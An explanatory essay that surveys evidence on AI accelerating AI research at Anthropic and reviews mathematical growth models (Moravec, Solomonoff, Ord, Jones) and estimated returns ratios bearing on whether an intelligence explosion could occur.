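METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* gives the newest estimate of the overall pace. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and held about 15 interviews. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

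This estimate relies less on self-reports. Using an index that combines many benchmark scores, METR found that Anthropic's models had gained points 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that the speedup did not come from faster growth in the company's training compute.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. If the pace doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2 times the original. Progress is then about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI, close to what Kwa had calculated from lines of code.

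By Greenblatt's formula, that would take researchers who are about 2.5 times as productive. In the staff polls, the figure was 12 times. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and one person's gain is not the whole company's. Part of the gap may be real, if AI helps enormously with some work that was never limiting the company's progress.

Anthropic's researchers used AI mainly as an assistant. Interviewees told METR that work AI did entirely on its own was still a small part of the acceleration, though METR saw signs that such work would soon matter more. The evidence so far is mostly about people working with AI.

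Outsiders can't check much of this. TheZvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the report's statement that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the removal in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help others go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up research but said it was "hard to say exactly how much". KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also judged that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration.

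METR's result surprised many researchers, including some at METR. In April, Anthropic had said that AI was well short of doubling the company's pace. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. TheZvi was not surprised, and thought a naive extrapolation implied that AI systems would be improving themselves without people within a year.

There are still reasons to doubt that AI has had such a large effect. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast by comparison. The index also measures tasks that are easy to check, which companies have learned to train for. Epoch AI, a research group, found faster progress on three of four measures of AI ability, concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can mark the answers. New training methods could explain much of this, whether or not AI helped to develop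 them. METR itself thinks causes other than AI played a large role in the acceleration of late 2025.

Public research on algorithms is also hard to reconcile with a doubling. If the breakdown by Genewein and colleagues applied to Anthropic, doubling the overall pace without faster growth in computing would require algorithms to improve about three times as fast as before. Yet METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found no appreciable acceleration in the public record of algorithmic optimisation as of August. METR found this puzzling, because AI had already beaten the best known solutions to several optimisation problems at very little cost.

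Secrecy may be part of the explanation, since companies rarely publish their best algorithms. They also hold back their best models. TheZvi concedes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see a steady trend with a single jump at Mythos. The case for a lasting acceleration is much stronger with the unreleased models included.

It is harder to tell whether the pace is still increasing. Anthropic estimated at least 1.5 times the old pace when it released Opus 5.5, and later 1.7 times when it released Haiku 5.5. METR's estimate of 1.9 is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. All three figures lie within the confidence interval for METR's estimate, so the apparent rise may not be real.

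## When feedback makes progress accelerate

Even if AI has made progress at Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast, the pace could stay there. For progress to keep speeding up, each gain has to lead to further gains that are large enough to matter. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky explains this with a story about a friend who earns $100,000 a year, spends all of it, and has just heard about compound interest.

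The friend buys a ten-year bond for $10,000 that pays $500 a year, planning to spend the interest and replace the bond when it matures. Income rises once, from $100,000 to $100,500 a year, and stays there. The friend then offers to invest 0.1% of all income, including the interest. Now every gain leads to another, but at 5% interest, income would take about 14,000 years to double. Finally, the friend proposes starting with $100,000 in bonds and reinvesting 80% of the interest. The value of the bonds then grows by 4% a year and doubles about every 18 years. Reinvesting all the interest would cut that to 14 years.

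In all three plans, the friend uses earnings to increase earnings, but the results differ widely. The chip designers' loop could resemble any of the three plans.

Yudkowsky tests the strength of feedback by imagining that $10,000 falls out of the sky for a friend. If the friend invests a fixed $100 a year, they spend the windfall and their later income doesn't change. If they always invest half of any extra money, their income is $250 a year higher from then on. For chip designers, the windfall is a delivery of computers from ten years ahead, and the strength of the feedback is measured by how much the delivery changes the pace of progress.

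The pace that matters here is the percentage growth rate, because Yudkowsky asked whether better computers would shorten the time to Intel's next doubling.

Hanson objected in the comments on the post that Yudkowsky had not defined the difference between a "tremendous" influence and a "fractional" one. Measuring the strength of the feedback as a number avoids having to draw that line. Suppose designers receive computers 100 times as fast. If computer speed then doubles 100 times as often, the feedback strength is 1. If it doubles 10 times as often, the strength is ½, because 10 is 100 to the power ½. If it doubles no more often than before, the strength is 0. Yudkowsky's guess for Intel, a speed-up of about 6%, gives a strength of roughly 0.012.

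With feedback that weak, something else must explain why computers improved exponentially. Yudkowsky suggested that Intel might spend as much as it takes, and no more, to improve each generation of chips by a certain percentage, because that is what the market rewards.

### Researchers who run on their own chips

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec worked out what happens when the feedback is strong. He assumed that the effects of separate discoveries multiply. A better sorting method might halve the computation a task needs, a better processor design might double what the same number of logic gates can do, and a better circuit might fit twice as many gates into the same space. Together, these improvements would make the computer eight times as fast.

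If W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers and V is their speed, then

V = exp(W),

where exp(W) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power W. Each equal addition to knowledge multiplies speed by the same factor. Moravec chose the units so that no other constants are needed.

Suppose first that a fixed number of people do all the research without help from computers. Knowledge, W, grows at a constant rate, so dW/dt = 1, and computer speed grows exponentially. This is ordinary Moore's law, and it involves no feedback.

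Now suppose that computers do all the research, at a rate proportional to their speed, so that dW/dt = V. Each time speed doubles, the next doubling takes half as long. The solution is V = −1/t, where t is negative and increases toward zero. Speed is ¼ at time −4, ½ at time −2, 1 at time −1 and 2 at time −½. It passes every finite level before time 0.

Yudkowsky reached the same equation in 2008 by imagining that Intel's engineers were software running on the chips they designed. The rest of the economy runs on the chips too, and the engineers have robots that get faster at the same rate. Yudkowsky let y stand for the total time the engineers have experienced. If chip speed depends on how long they have worked, it is e^y. But chip speed also determines how quickly they experience time, so

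dy/dt = e^y.

The first doubling takes 18 months, the second nine and the third four and a half, so all the doublings would be over within three years.

This argument assumes that progress depends on how much time the researchers experience rather than how much calendar time passes. We can't test this assumption against the history of computing, because the two have always been the same for human researchers. Yudkowsky preferred to measure progress by the researchers' time because research causes the progress.

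The imaginary engineers pass the windfall test easily. Chips six doublings ahead of their own would make them 64 times as fast, so progress would also speed up 64-fold, which is a feedback strength of 1. If the next breakthrough took ten years of work at human speed, engineers running 1,000 times as fast would find it in less than four days. But if there were no further breakthroughs to find, their speed would stop rising.

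Yudkowsky called the scenario unrealistic and not very interesting because it makes minds faster without making them smarter. Hanson called it "extremely stark" and said it left out the usual items in even the simplest growth models. Those models typically include the number of workers, the stock of machines and buildings, and how much people invest. Some of the missing items would make growth even faster. For example, Yudkowsky acknowledged that the economy could run more copies of the engineers as computing became cheaper.

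Other items would slow it down. The assumption about robots matters a lot, because it means the engineers can build factories as quickly as they think. If building factories took half the time for each generation of chips, and that half never got shorter, engineers 64 times as fast would make progress slightly less than twice as fast. The feedback strength would then be only about 0.16 over that range, even though the engineers run on the chips.

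Hanson also pointed out that people use "recursive" to mean either that growth accelerates or that several things help each other grow. Showing that things help each other grow doesn't settle whether growth accelerates. Yudkowsky replied that he meant neither, and that adding a recursion meant replacing an equation in which progress depends on time with one in which it depends on earlier progress.

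### When people and computers work together

Moravec thought the most realistic case was one in which people keep working at a steady pace and computers gradually overtake them. He represented this by adding the two contributions:

dW/dt = 1 + V.

The 1 is people's contribution to the research, and V is computers' contribution. Suppose computers start out contributing a thousandth as much as people, and people working alone would double computer speed every 18 months.

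| Year | Computers' contribution (people's = 1) | Pace of progress compared with people alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 1.001 times |
| 6 | 0.016 | 1.02 times |
| 9 | 0.068 | 1.07 times |
| 12 | 0.34 | 1.3 times |
| 13.45 | 1 | 2 times |
| 14.5 | 4.3 | 5.3 times |
| 14.9 | 42 | 43 times |
| 14.95 | Has passed every finite level | Has passed every finite level |

The crossover comes after about 13 and a half years, followed by the singularity 18 months later. For most of the time before that, progress would look like ordinary exponential growth. Computers are less than two months ahead of the old trend after nine years, and less than eight months ahead after 12. Someone could easily attribute such a small lead to a few good years.

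If computers start out contributing less, the crossover comes later, but the last stage is no slower. If they began at a millionth of the human contribution, the crossover would come after more than 28 years, and the singularity would still follow 18 months later.

This largely answers Hanson's objection that decades of feedback had left growth rates steady, since the model also has a long period of steady growth rates. Unlike in Finney's example, growth never levels off, because computers also shorten the doubling time.

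But we would also see a steady record if the feedback were weak and stayed weak. The model shows that the record is compatible with a later explosion, but this is not evidence that one is coming.

The model is easy to misuse as a forecast. If AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast as people would alone, as METR's figures for Anthropic suggest, then computers contribute 0.7 times as much as people. In the model, the singularity would then be only about 1.3 of the old doubling times away. This forecast assumes that people and computers are interchangeable, but growth could stall if some of the research needed people. It also assumes that V = exp(W), which means improvements never get harder to find. Moravec thought this was "surely too optimistic".

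### Solomonoff's growing community

Hanson's complaint about missing growth factors applies less to an older model in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985), which includes the money people spend on AI. The model describes a community of human and artificial computer scientists that begins to grow once AI has roughly human ability in some fields. The number of humans stays the same, and people spend a fixed sum each year on adding AI researchers.

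Two equations describe this. Let c be the size of the community, starting at 1, and let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, also starting at 1. Then

dc/dt = Rx, and

d(ln x)/dt = Ac,

where R is the rate of spending and A is a constant. The first equation means that the same money adds more researchers as computing gets cheaper. The second means that computing gets cheaper faster as the community grows. Solomonoff set A so that a community of the original size would double the computing power per dollar every four years. When the community is twice that size, the doubling takes two years.

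R = 1 means that a year's spending at the starting price would buy as much research capacity as the whole human community has. At that level, the model reaches infinity after about four and a half years. With a tenth of that spending it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth a little over 21. Cutting the budget by 99% therefore makes the wait for the singularity less than five times as long, because most of the growth comes from falling prices.

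Solomonoff predicted that the community would be at least 100 times as large after the 11 years, but not infinite. He wrote that infinities in science usually mark the point where the equations stop being valid. Even that growth depended on computing continuing to get cheaper. Past gains had required radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. He could see enough new technologies coming for several more factors of ten, but beyond that he had only faith based on past performance.

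In an afterthought, he suggested that the feedback might be stronger than his equations implied. Speech limits how quickly human scientists can share ideas, whereas all the parts of one large machine could have rapid access to each other. Doubling the machine's size might therefore more than double its scientific output.

Solomonoff's model is now better known in a simpler form, in which each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The philosopher Toby Ord retells it this way in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, leaving out the human scientists and the budget. The series does not appear in the 1985 paper.

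Yudkowsky had used the same idea on a mailing list in 1996, writing that computer power would go to infinity four years after computers matched human researchers. Hanson replied that computer power is not the same as smartness. In 1998 Yudkowsky described the series of doublings as an illustration of positive feedback rather than a technical argument, since nothing justified assuming that it would continue forever.

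### The growth exponent

Moravec tried weakening his assumption that every discovery multiplies the effects of all the others, because some new knowledge makes old knowledge obsolete and searching through a growing stock of knowledge may take more computing. He found that his model still produced a singularity if speed rose only with the exponential of the square root of knowledge, or of its fourth root. Growth was merely exponential when speed equalled knowledge, but he was surprised to find a singularity again when speed equalled the square of knowledge.

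Economists often describe this range of possibilities with a single equation,

dA/dt = kA^r,

where A is capability, k is a constant and r is the growth exponent. The exponent shows how the rate of improvement responds to capability. The table assumes that the first doubling takes two years.

| r | Effect of doubling A on the gain per year | Length of the first three doublings, in years | Result |
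|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 2, 4, 8 | Growth in a straight line |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 2, 2.8, 4 | Faster than a straight line, slower than exponential |
| 1 | 2 times | 2, 2, 2 | Exponential growth |
| 1.1 | 2.1 times | 2, 1.9, 1.7 | Singularity after about 30 years |
| 1.5 | 2.8 times | 2, 1.4, 1 | Singularity after about 7 years |
| 2 | 4 times | 2, 1, 0.5 | Singularity after 4 years |

The design team described at the beginning fits this pattern. For that team, r was 2 if every design took the same amount of work, 1 if the work doubled each round, about 0.4 if it tripled, and 0 if it quadrupled. The exponent r therefore combines how much help better computers give with how much harder each improvement is to find.

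If the difficulty never changes, r is 1 plus the feedback strength. Yudkowsky's software engineers have a feedback strength of 1, so r = 2. For the real Intel, his guess gives r = 1.012. This is still above 1, so the equation has a singularity, but only after about 175 years. The doubling time takes 87 years to fall from 18 months to nine.

Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, showed that this holds in general. As r falls towards 1, the singularity moves further into the future, but it disappears only when r reaches 1. In practice, how far r is above 1 matters more than whether it is above 1, because a singularity 175 years away matters little if the model is unlikely to fit for even 20 years.

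The inventor Ray Kurzweil proposed a model in which progress accelerates without reaching a singularity. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to one of his books, starts with Moravec's variables but makes computer speed proportional to knowledge, which gives exponential growth. It then adds exponential growth in the resources people devote to computing, so the percentage growth rate rises forever, but capability is finite at every date. As evidence, Kurzweil wrote that computer power had doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle and every year by the time he wrote.

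In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Anders Sandberg surveys these models and asks why Kurzweil's resources for computing should grow on a fixed schedule. If more knowledge also made the economy grow faster, and so increased those resources, the model would again produce a singularity. Kurzweil's conclusion therefore depends on leaving out the effect of knowledge on economic growth.

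Kurzweil also found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy. Economists have rejected exponents above 1 for much the same reason. Sandberg thinks this objection asks too much, because a model can be useful without holding forever. Newton's theory of gravity has singularities too, and physicists take them as signs of where the theory stops applying.

### Between exponential and singular

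In the table, every exponent above 1 produces a singularity, which makes it look as though growth faster than exponential must be singular. But this is only true because the equation allows nothing except powers of A. Suppose instead that

dA/dt = A(1 + log A).

Moravec solved this equation in 2003. Starting from 1, capability reaches about 6 after one unit of time, about 600 after two and nearly 200 million after three. The growth rate keeps rising, but capability never becomes infinite in a finite time.

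Ord gives a way to tell which equations produce a singularity. If capability grows at a rate f(A), a small gain dA takes a time dA/f(A). Adding up these times for every gain from the starting level to infinity gives

t* = ∫ dA/f(A).

If the total is finite, capability passes every level by time t*. If it is infinite, capability may still grow extremely fast, but no such time exists. For A(1 + log A), the total is infinite, though only just. Squaring the bracket makes the total finite and produces a singularity.

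An equation like this could arise if A were the number of AI researchers and each one benefited slightly from the others, in proportion to the logarithm of their number. But Ord considers this a narrow range of cases, and growth could easily fall outside it if improvements get harder to find. The range becomes much wider once the model includes the time each loop takes.

### Why the rounds have to get shorter

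All the equations so far assume that each gain in capability starts to help immediately, but engineers have to finish a chip or AI model before they can use it to build the next one. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) derives its continuous equation from a series of separate updates by letting the time between them shrink to zero. This is a good approximation if the updates are very close together, but it ignores the delays that might prevent a singularity.

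Ord compares the loop to the howl of a microphone placed too close to a loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps too short for most people to notice. In AI and chip design, a step can take months or years.

To deal with this, Ord treats each round separately. Each one takes a certain time, the generation time, and adds a certain gain. Ord proves that growth is singular if and only if two conditions hold:

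1. The generation times add up to a finite total.
2. The gains add up to more than any finite amount.

If the generation times have no finite total, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so capability is still finite on that date. If the gains have a finite total, capability never rises above a certain level. If the generation times have a finite total and the gains do not, infinitely many rounds happen before a fixed date, and they take capability past every level.

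A singularity requires the rounds to shorten fast enough that infinitely many fit into a finite time. If they last one year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, the first thousand take about seven and a half years and the first million about 14. The total grows slowly but without limit, so there can be no singularity. Rounds lasting one year, a quarter of a year, a ninth, a sixteenth and so on would take less than 20 months in total, even if there were infinitely many.

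A larger gain per round can't make up for rounds that shrink too slowly. To show this, Ord compares two loops. In the first, the nth round takes 1/n years and multiplies capability by 2^A, where A is its current level. In the second, the nth round takes slightly less time, 1/n^1.01 years, and adds only 1/n to capability. Only the second loop has a singularity.

Ord's theorem settles whether growth is singular, but that may matter little in practice, because it doesn't determine how soon a loop transforms the world. The first loop has no singularity, yet if it starts from a capability of 1, four rounds take it to 2, 8, 2,048 and then a number with 620 digits, all in just over two years. The second loop reaches a singularity after about 100 years, but gains only about 14 points in the first 13. Anyone living through both would regard the first as the explosion.

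The same reasoning shows why relying on doubling times is risky, since they combine the length of a round with the gain it brings. Suppose every round takes six months, and successive rounds multiply capability by 2, 4 and 16. The doubling time falls from six months to three and then to one and a half, and it will approach zero if the pattern continues. But there are only two rounds a year, so capability can't become infinite in a finite time.

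### What a minimum generation time does

In the simplified version of Solomonoff's model, the rounds take two years, one year, half a year and so on, and each doubles capability. The times add up to four years and the gains have no limit, so both of Ord's conditions hold. Now suppose no round can be shorter than some minimum, perhaps because a factory needs time to make the chips. The table shows what happens if capability starts at 1.

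| Shortest possible round | Capability at year 4 | Growth per year after that |
|---|---|---|
| None | Has passed every finite level | – |
| 1 day | 2,048 | About 10^110-fold |
| 1 month | 64 | 4,096-fold |
| 3 months | 32 | 16-fold |
| 6 months | 16 | 4-fold |
| 11 months | 8 | About 2-fold |

A minimum of one day replaces infinity with 2,048. That removes the singularity, but growth is still explosive, with a doubling every day after that until it soon runs into some other limit. With a minimum of 11 months, growth is only a little faster than a doubling every year. OpenAI's first Jalapeño chip would have taken 11 months even if the work from code to tape-out had needed no time, so for chips the last row may be closer to the truth than the first.

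Early data would not reveal the minimum. In every row except the last, capability follows the same path for the first three and a half years and reaches 8. Someone who fitted a curve to those years would predict a singularity within six months, even in the case where growth was about to settle at fourfold a year.

AI involves many feedback loops with very different generation times. In Ord's examples, developing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades, finding better ways to train models takes months, and rewriting the software that lets a model act as an agent takes seconds. The fastest loop doesn't necessarily set the pace, because an agent that keeps rewriting its surrounding software while the model stays the same will probably soon run out of useful changes. The next large gain then has to come from a slower loop.

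Ord thinks every loop probably has some minimum duration. If each round improves capability by a constant percentage, growth levels off at a fast but steady percentage rate, an outcome *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes as quite plausible. Growth then slows only when capability approaches a ceiling. If each round instead added a fixed amount, capability would eventually grow linearly.

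Because so much depends on how short the rounds can get, Ord suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training. These figures would help show how much shorter the rounds could still get, but they would not be enough to determine whether an explosion was under way. That depends on growth at levels of capability nobody has reached, where it could speed up enough to produce a singularity or become too slow for one.

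An exponent above 1 in recent data is therefore some evidence for an explosion, but not strong evidence. Even if an explosion is coming, the exponent may be too close to 1 for us to measure the difference. In the example where computers began with a thousandth of the human contribution, the exponent rises from 1 towards 2 as computers take over the work. After nine years, with the singularity only six years away, it is about 1.06. Measures of AI capability are much too rough to distinguish that from 1.

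## Does each improvement get harder to find?

We can also test the premise of sustained gains by comparing how much more research each improvement takes than the last with how much more research the improved computers can do.

Bloom, Jones and colleagues' *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) found that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), which covered an earlier version of the paper, reported that research productivity in the semiconductor industry fell by about 6.8% a year. At that rate, it halves about every ten years.

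Chip density kept doubling about every two years, so a chart of it would not show that each researcher was contributing less. The growth rate is the number of researchers multiplied by what each contributes, so it stays the same if there are 18 times as many researchers and each is an eighteenth as productive. With the workforce of the early 1970s, a doubling would now take 36 years if the time needed depended only on the number of researchers. Later researchers also had far better computers, so the work itself probably became more than 18 times as hard.

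The economist Brad DeLong, in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, was not surprised by this. By his count, density had doubled 25 times since the early 1970s, so the next doubling would add about 32 million times as much density as the first. Productivity, measured as the density each researcher adds, had risen more than a million-fold. But percentage gains are the better measure for the loop, because doubling a computer's speed lets it do about twice as much research, whatever its starting speed.

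Even in percentage terms, the fall in research productivity is less discouraging than it sounds. At 6.8% a year, productivity takes about 43 years to fall 18-fold, and chip density doubles about 21 times in that period. Research effort doubled only about four times, so each doubling of effort produced about five doublings of density. If the researchers had been programs running on the chips, better chips would have added far more research than the next doubling needed.

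That comparison is too generous, because chip research also needs laboratories and factories. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that Bloom and colleagues measured research by spending, which covers equipment as well as people, so extra researchers alone would have achieved less. Still, the premise of sustained gains fails only if better computers add to research more slowly than ideas get harder to find.

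### Jones's equation

The economist Charles Jones put both effects into one equation in 1995:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β).

A is the level of technology, L is research effort and δ is a constant. The exponent λ accounts for researchers repeating each other's work or getting in each other's way. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is ½, doubling them makes progress only about 1.4 times as fast.

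The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A makes its role clearer:

percentage growth rate = δL^λ / A^β.

If β is 1, each time technology doubles, the same researchers produce half the percentage growth they did before. If β is 0, ideas never get harder to find.

If the number of researchers is fixed and β is above 0, percentage growth slows. It stays steady only if L^λ grows as fast as A^β, in which case each doubling of research effort yields λ/β doublings of technology. The returns ratio, λ/β, is about 5 for chips, based on the figures above.

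Now suppose that AI does all the research. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so

L = C × A,

where C is computing power and A is now the efficiency of the software. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β).

If computing power is fixed, everything except the last term is constant. Growth is faster than exponential when the exponent, 1 + λ − β, is above 1, which means λ is greater than β. Each doubling of efficiency multiplies the rate at which the AI researchers make progress by 2^λ, but makes a given percentage gain 2^β times as hard.

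Papers that discuss this condition use the letter r for different quantities. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord uses r for the growth exponent, 1 + λ − β. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson use r for the returns ratio, λ/β. Both quantities exceed 1 when λ is greater than β, but their values can differ. If λ is 1 and β is ½, the returns ratio is 2 and the growth exponent is 1.5. If both parameters are half as large, the returns ratio is still 2, but the growth exponent is only 1.25 and the acceleration is gentler.

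The condition doesn't require improvements to get easier. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) sets a stricter standard for recursive self-improvement, which requires each system to be able to make a comparable further improvement with less work than the last one needed. A loop could speed up for years without meeting that standard, because the work done each month can grow faster than the work each improvement takes. Sunehag accepts that progress can accelerate in this way.

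### A ratio of 0.7 and a ratio of 1.3

Suppose that AI does all the research with fixed computing power, that no work is duplicated, and that the first doubling of software efficiency takes 30 days. The table compares returns ratios of 0.7 and 1.3. The research needed for the first doubling counts as 1.

| Doubling | Research needed, ratio 0.7 | Time taken, ratio 0.7 | Research needed, ratio 1.3 | Time taken, ratio 1.3 |
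|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 30 days | 1 | 30 days |
| 2nd | 2.7 | 40 days | 1.7 | 26 days |
| 3rd | 7.2 | 54 days | 2.9 | 22 days |
| 4th | 19.5 | 73 days | 5.0 | 19 days |
| 5th | 52.5 | 98 days | 8.4 | 16 days |
| 10th | 7,420 | 435 days | 121 | 7 days |

Improvements get harder to find whether the ratio is 0.7 or 1.3. At 0.7, each doubling takes 2.7 times as much research as the last, but the AI workforce only doubles, so each doubling takes 35% longer. At 1.3, each doubling takes 1.7 times as much research, so the doubled workforce completes it in about 15% less time.

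Five doublings, which make software 32 times as efficient, take almost ten months with the lower ratio and under four months with the higher one. Ten doublings, a gain of about a thousandfold, take almost four and a half years with the lower ratio and less than five and a half months with the higher one. Taken literally, the higher ratio implies a singularity, meaning infinite efficiency, after 203 days.

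The lower ratio still gives very fast progress in the first year. Forethought uses it in an example and compares the resulting thirtyfold gain to the recent yearly improvement in leading AI systems, which includes the effects of better hardware and higher spending. In the example, the gain would come from software alone, and the AI would already be good enough to do all the research.

The 30-day starting point is a guess. Eth and Davidson estimated that software efficiency was doubling about every six months, and suggested that a huge AI workforce might shorten this to a month or two. If the first doubling took six months, every time in the table would be about six times as long. The example also assumes researchers can use each gain immediately, so it leaves out any minimum generation time.

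### Estimates for AI software

We can estimate the returns ratio before research is fully automated. Where human researchers have been improving software, we can compare how many times its efficiency doubled with how many times their total effort doubled. Most of the early estimates come from the work behind Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*.

The computing power needed to train an image-recognition program to a given standard halved about every nine months from 2012 to 2022. Epoch AI estimated research effort from the number of researchers in the field, and its central estimate of the ratio was 1.4. At that ratio, each doubling of efficiency takes about 1.6 times as much research as the last.

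The table includes later estimates as well. The ranges are 90% intervals, except for Tadepalli's and the one for chess, which are 95% intervals.

| Source | Field | Returns ratio | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Forethought | Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.5 to 1.1 |
| Forethought | Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 | – |
| Forethought | Solving logic puzzles (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 | – |
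| Forethought | Linear programming (a kind of optimisation) | 1.1 | – |
| Ho and Whitfill | Image recognition | 1.3 | 0.7 to 2.1 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.9 | 1.1 to 3.2 |
| Tadepalli | Language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges extend below it. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that in every field in Epoch AI's work except chess, the estimate was above 1, but not by a statistically significant amount. The estimate for chess is below 1, and its data are unusually good because ratings track the strength of programs over time. But Eth and Davidson considered image recognition more relevant than chess to leading AI systems.

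Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, used the number of published papers as a measure of research effort. Language models are the only case where their whole range of estimates for the ratio is above 1. But when they measured effort by OpenAI's staff and computing power instead, their figures implied a ratio slightly below 1. Those inputs had grown much faster than the number of papers, so the same progress appeared to require a larger increase in effort.

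The newest estimate is the closest to 1. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, compared how quickly AI is becoming more efficient with how quickly the leading AI companies are hiring. Efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year and staff about 2.4-fold, which gives a ratio of 1.07. In simulations that allowed for uncertainty in the data, the ratio was above 1 in 56% of cases. For an intelligence explosion, Tadepalli's model also requires AI to take over human tasks quickly enough, and both conditions held in 49% of cases. That 49% depends on the ranges Tadepalli chose for the inputs, so it is not the probability of an intelligence explosion.

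Some modellers simply assume a value. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation would affect the economy, uses a ratio of 1.25, based on Epoch AI's work. The ratio for technology in general appears to be much lower. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a λ of 0.75 and a β of 2.4 for the whole economy, which gives a ratio of about 0.3. The paper still calculates that rapidly growing AI research effort could bring more than 300 years' worth of technological progress in a decade. A ratio below 1 means the loop can't keep accelerating by itself, but other sources of growth, such as more computing power, can still make progress very fast.

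### What the estimates leave out

Researchers often borrow ideas from other fields. Modern language models, for example, use residual connections, which pass information past some of a network's layers and owe a lot to work on image recognition. Counting only papers about language would leave out that work. Ho and Whitfill think including academic research might raise the estimates based on AI companies' staff and computing power, because academic resources have probably grown more slowly.

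Most of the estimates also measure the wrong kind of efficiency. Jones's equation with L = C × A concerns the cost of running AI researchers, but most of the estimates concern the cost of training a model. Cheaper training can produce a more capable model for the same money, but it's unclear how many extra researchers the added capability is worth. Tadepalli relied mainly on the cost of running models that reach a fixed score on a set of difficult science questions. After adjusting for better hardware, that cost fell by a factor of about three each year. But the data covered only April 2024 to November 2025, so Tadepalli combined them with three estimates based on training.

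Those sources disagree widely. One study retrained old kinds of AI models with and without later innovations, and accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefits grow with the size of the computation contributed a factor of about 2,700. Everything else contributed a factor of only about 2.6, or about 9% a year. Combined with Tadepalli's figure for hiring, that 9% would give a returns ratio of 0.1, while an estimate of efficiency gains based on the cost of running models would give almost 1.4.

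The argument assumes that computing power is fixed, but all the data come from a period when it was growing rapidly. Each larger generation of computers may have opened up easy improvements that nobody had looked for at that scale. If so, returns would be lower once computing power stopped growing. The figure of 0.1 is probably too pessimistic, though, because researchers with fixed computing power could still look for methods that work well at the scale they already have.

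Experiments need computing power too. If computing power limits research as much as its share of spending suggests, Ho and Whitfill would divide their estimates by three, and all of the estimates would fall below 1. But in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used two versions of a model to test whether more labour can make up for scarce computing power, and got opposite answers.

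Eth and Davidson adjusted the estimates by judgement. They thought improvements made after a model's main training might double the ratio, and new abilities might double it again. This gave them a best guess of 1 to 4, which they reduced to between 0.5 and 2 because hardware would be fixed. The adjustments are larger than the gap between most of the original estimates and 1, so the data alone did not determine whether their answer was above or below 1.

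They also made a rough estimate for algorithms of all kinds. The typical algorithm in one survey became 28% more efficient each year on large problems, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7%, which gives a ratio of 4. But most programmers don't invent algorithms, and close to half of the families of algorithms in the survey barely improved over several decades.

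Even with a reliable ratio, we could not tell how quickly progress would accelerate. Chan and colleagues averaged Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three fields and got a λ of 1.40, a β of 1.01 and a ratio of about 1.4. If the first doubling takes four and a half months and nothing else slows progress, progress becomes ten times as fast after about 17 months. If both parameters were half as large, the ratio would be the same, but a tenfold speed-up would take about 32 months.

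The true parameters are probably smaller. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, but Jones included λ to allow for researchers duplicating each other's work, which should make progress less than twice as fast. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that such values are unrealistic. They hope the ratio is still about right, because the data constrain it more tightly than either parameter alone.

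The models also treat better AI as if it were simply more AI. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord points out that the equation with L = C × A describes an explosion of labour rather than of intelligence. Tadepalli points out that this would mean a company with enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If no number of average researchers can replace an outstanding one, growth in intelligence could matter much more than these estimates suggest. But intelligence may be harder to improve than efficiency, and nobody has a good measure of how fast it is growing.

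### Vinge's logarithm

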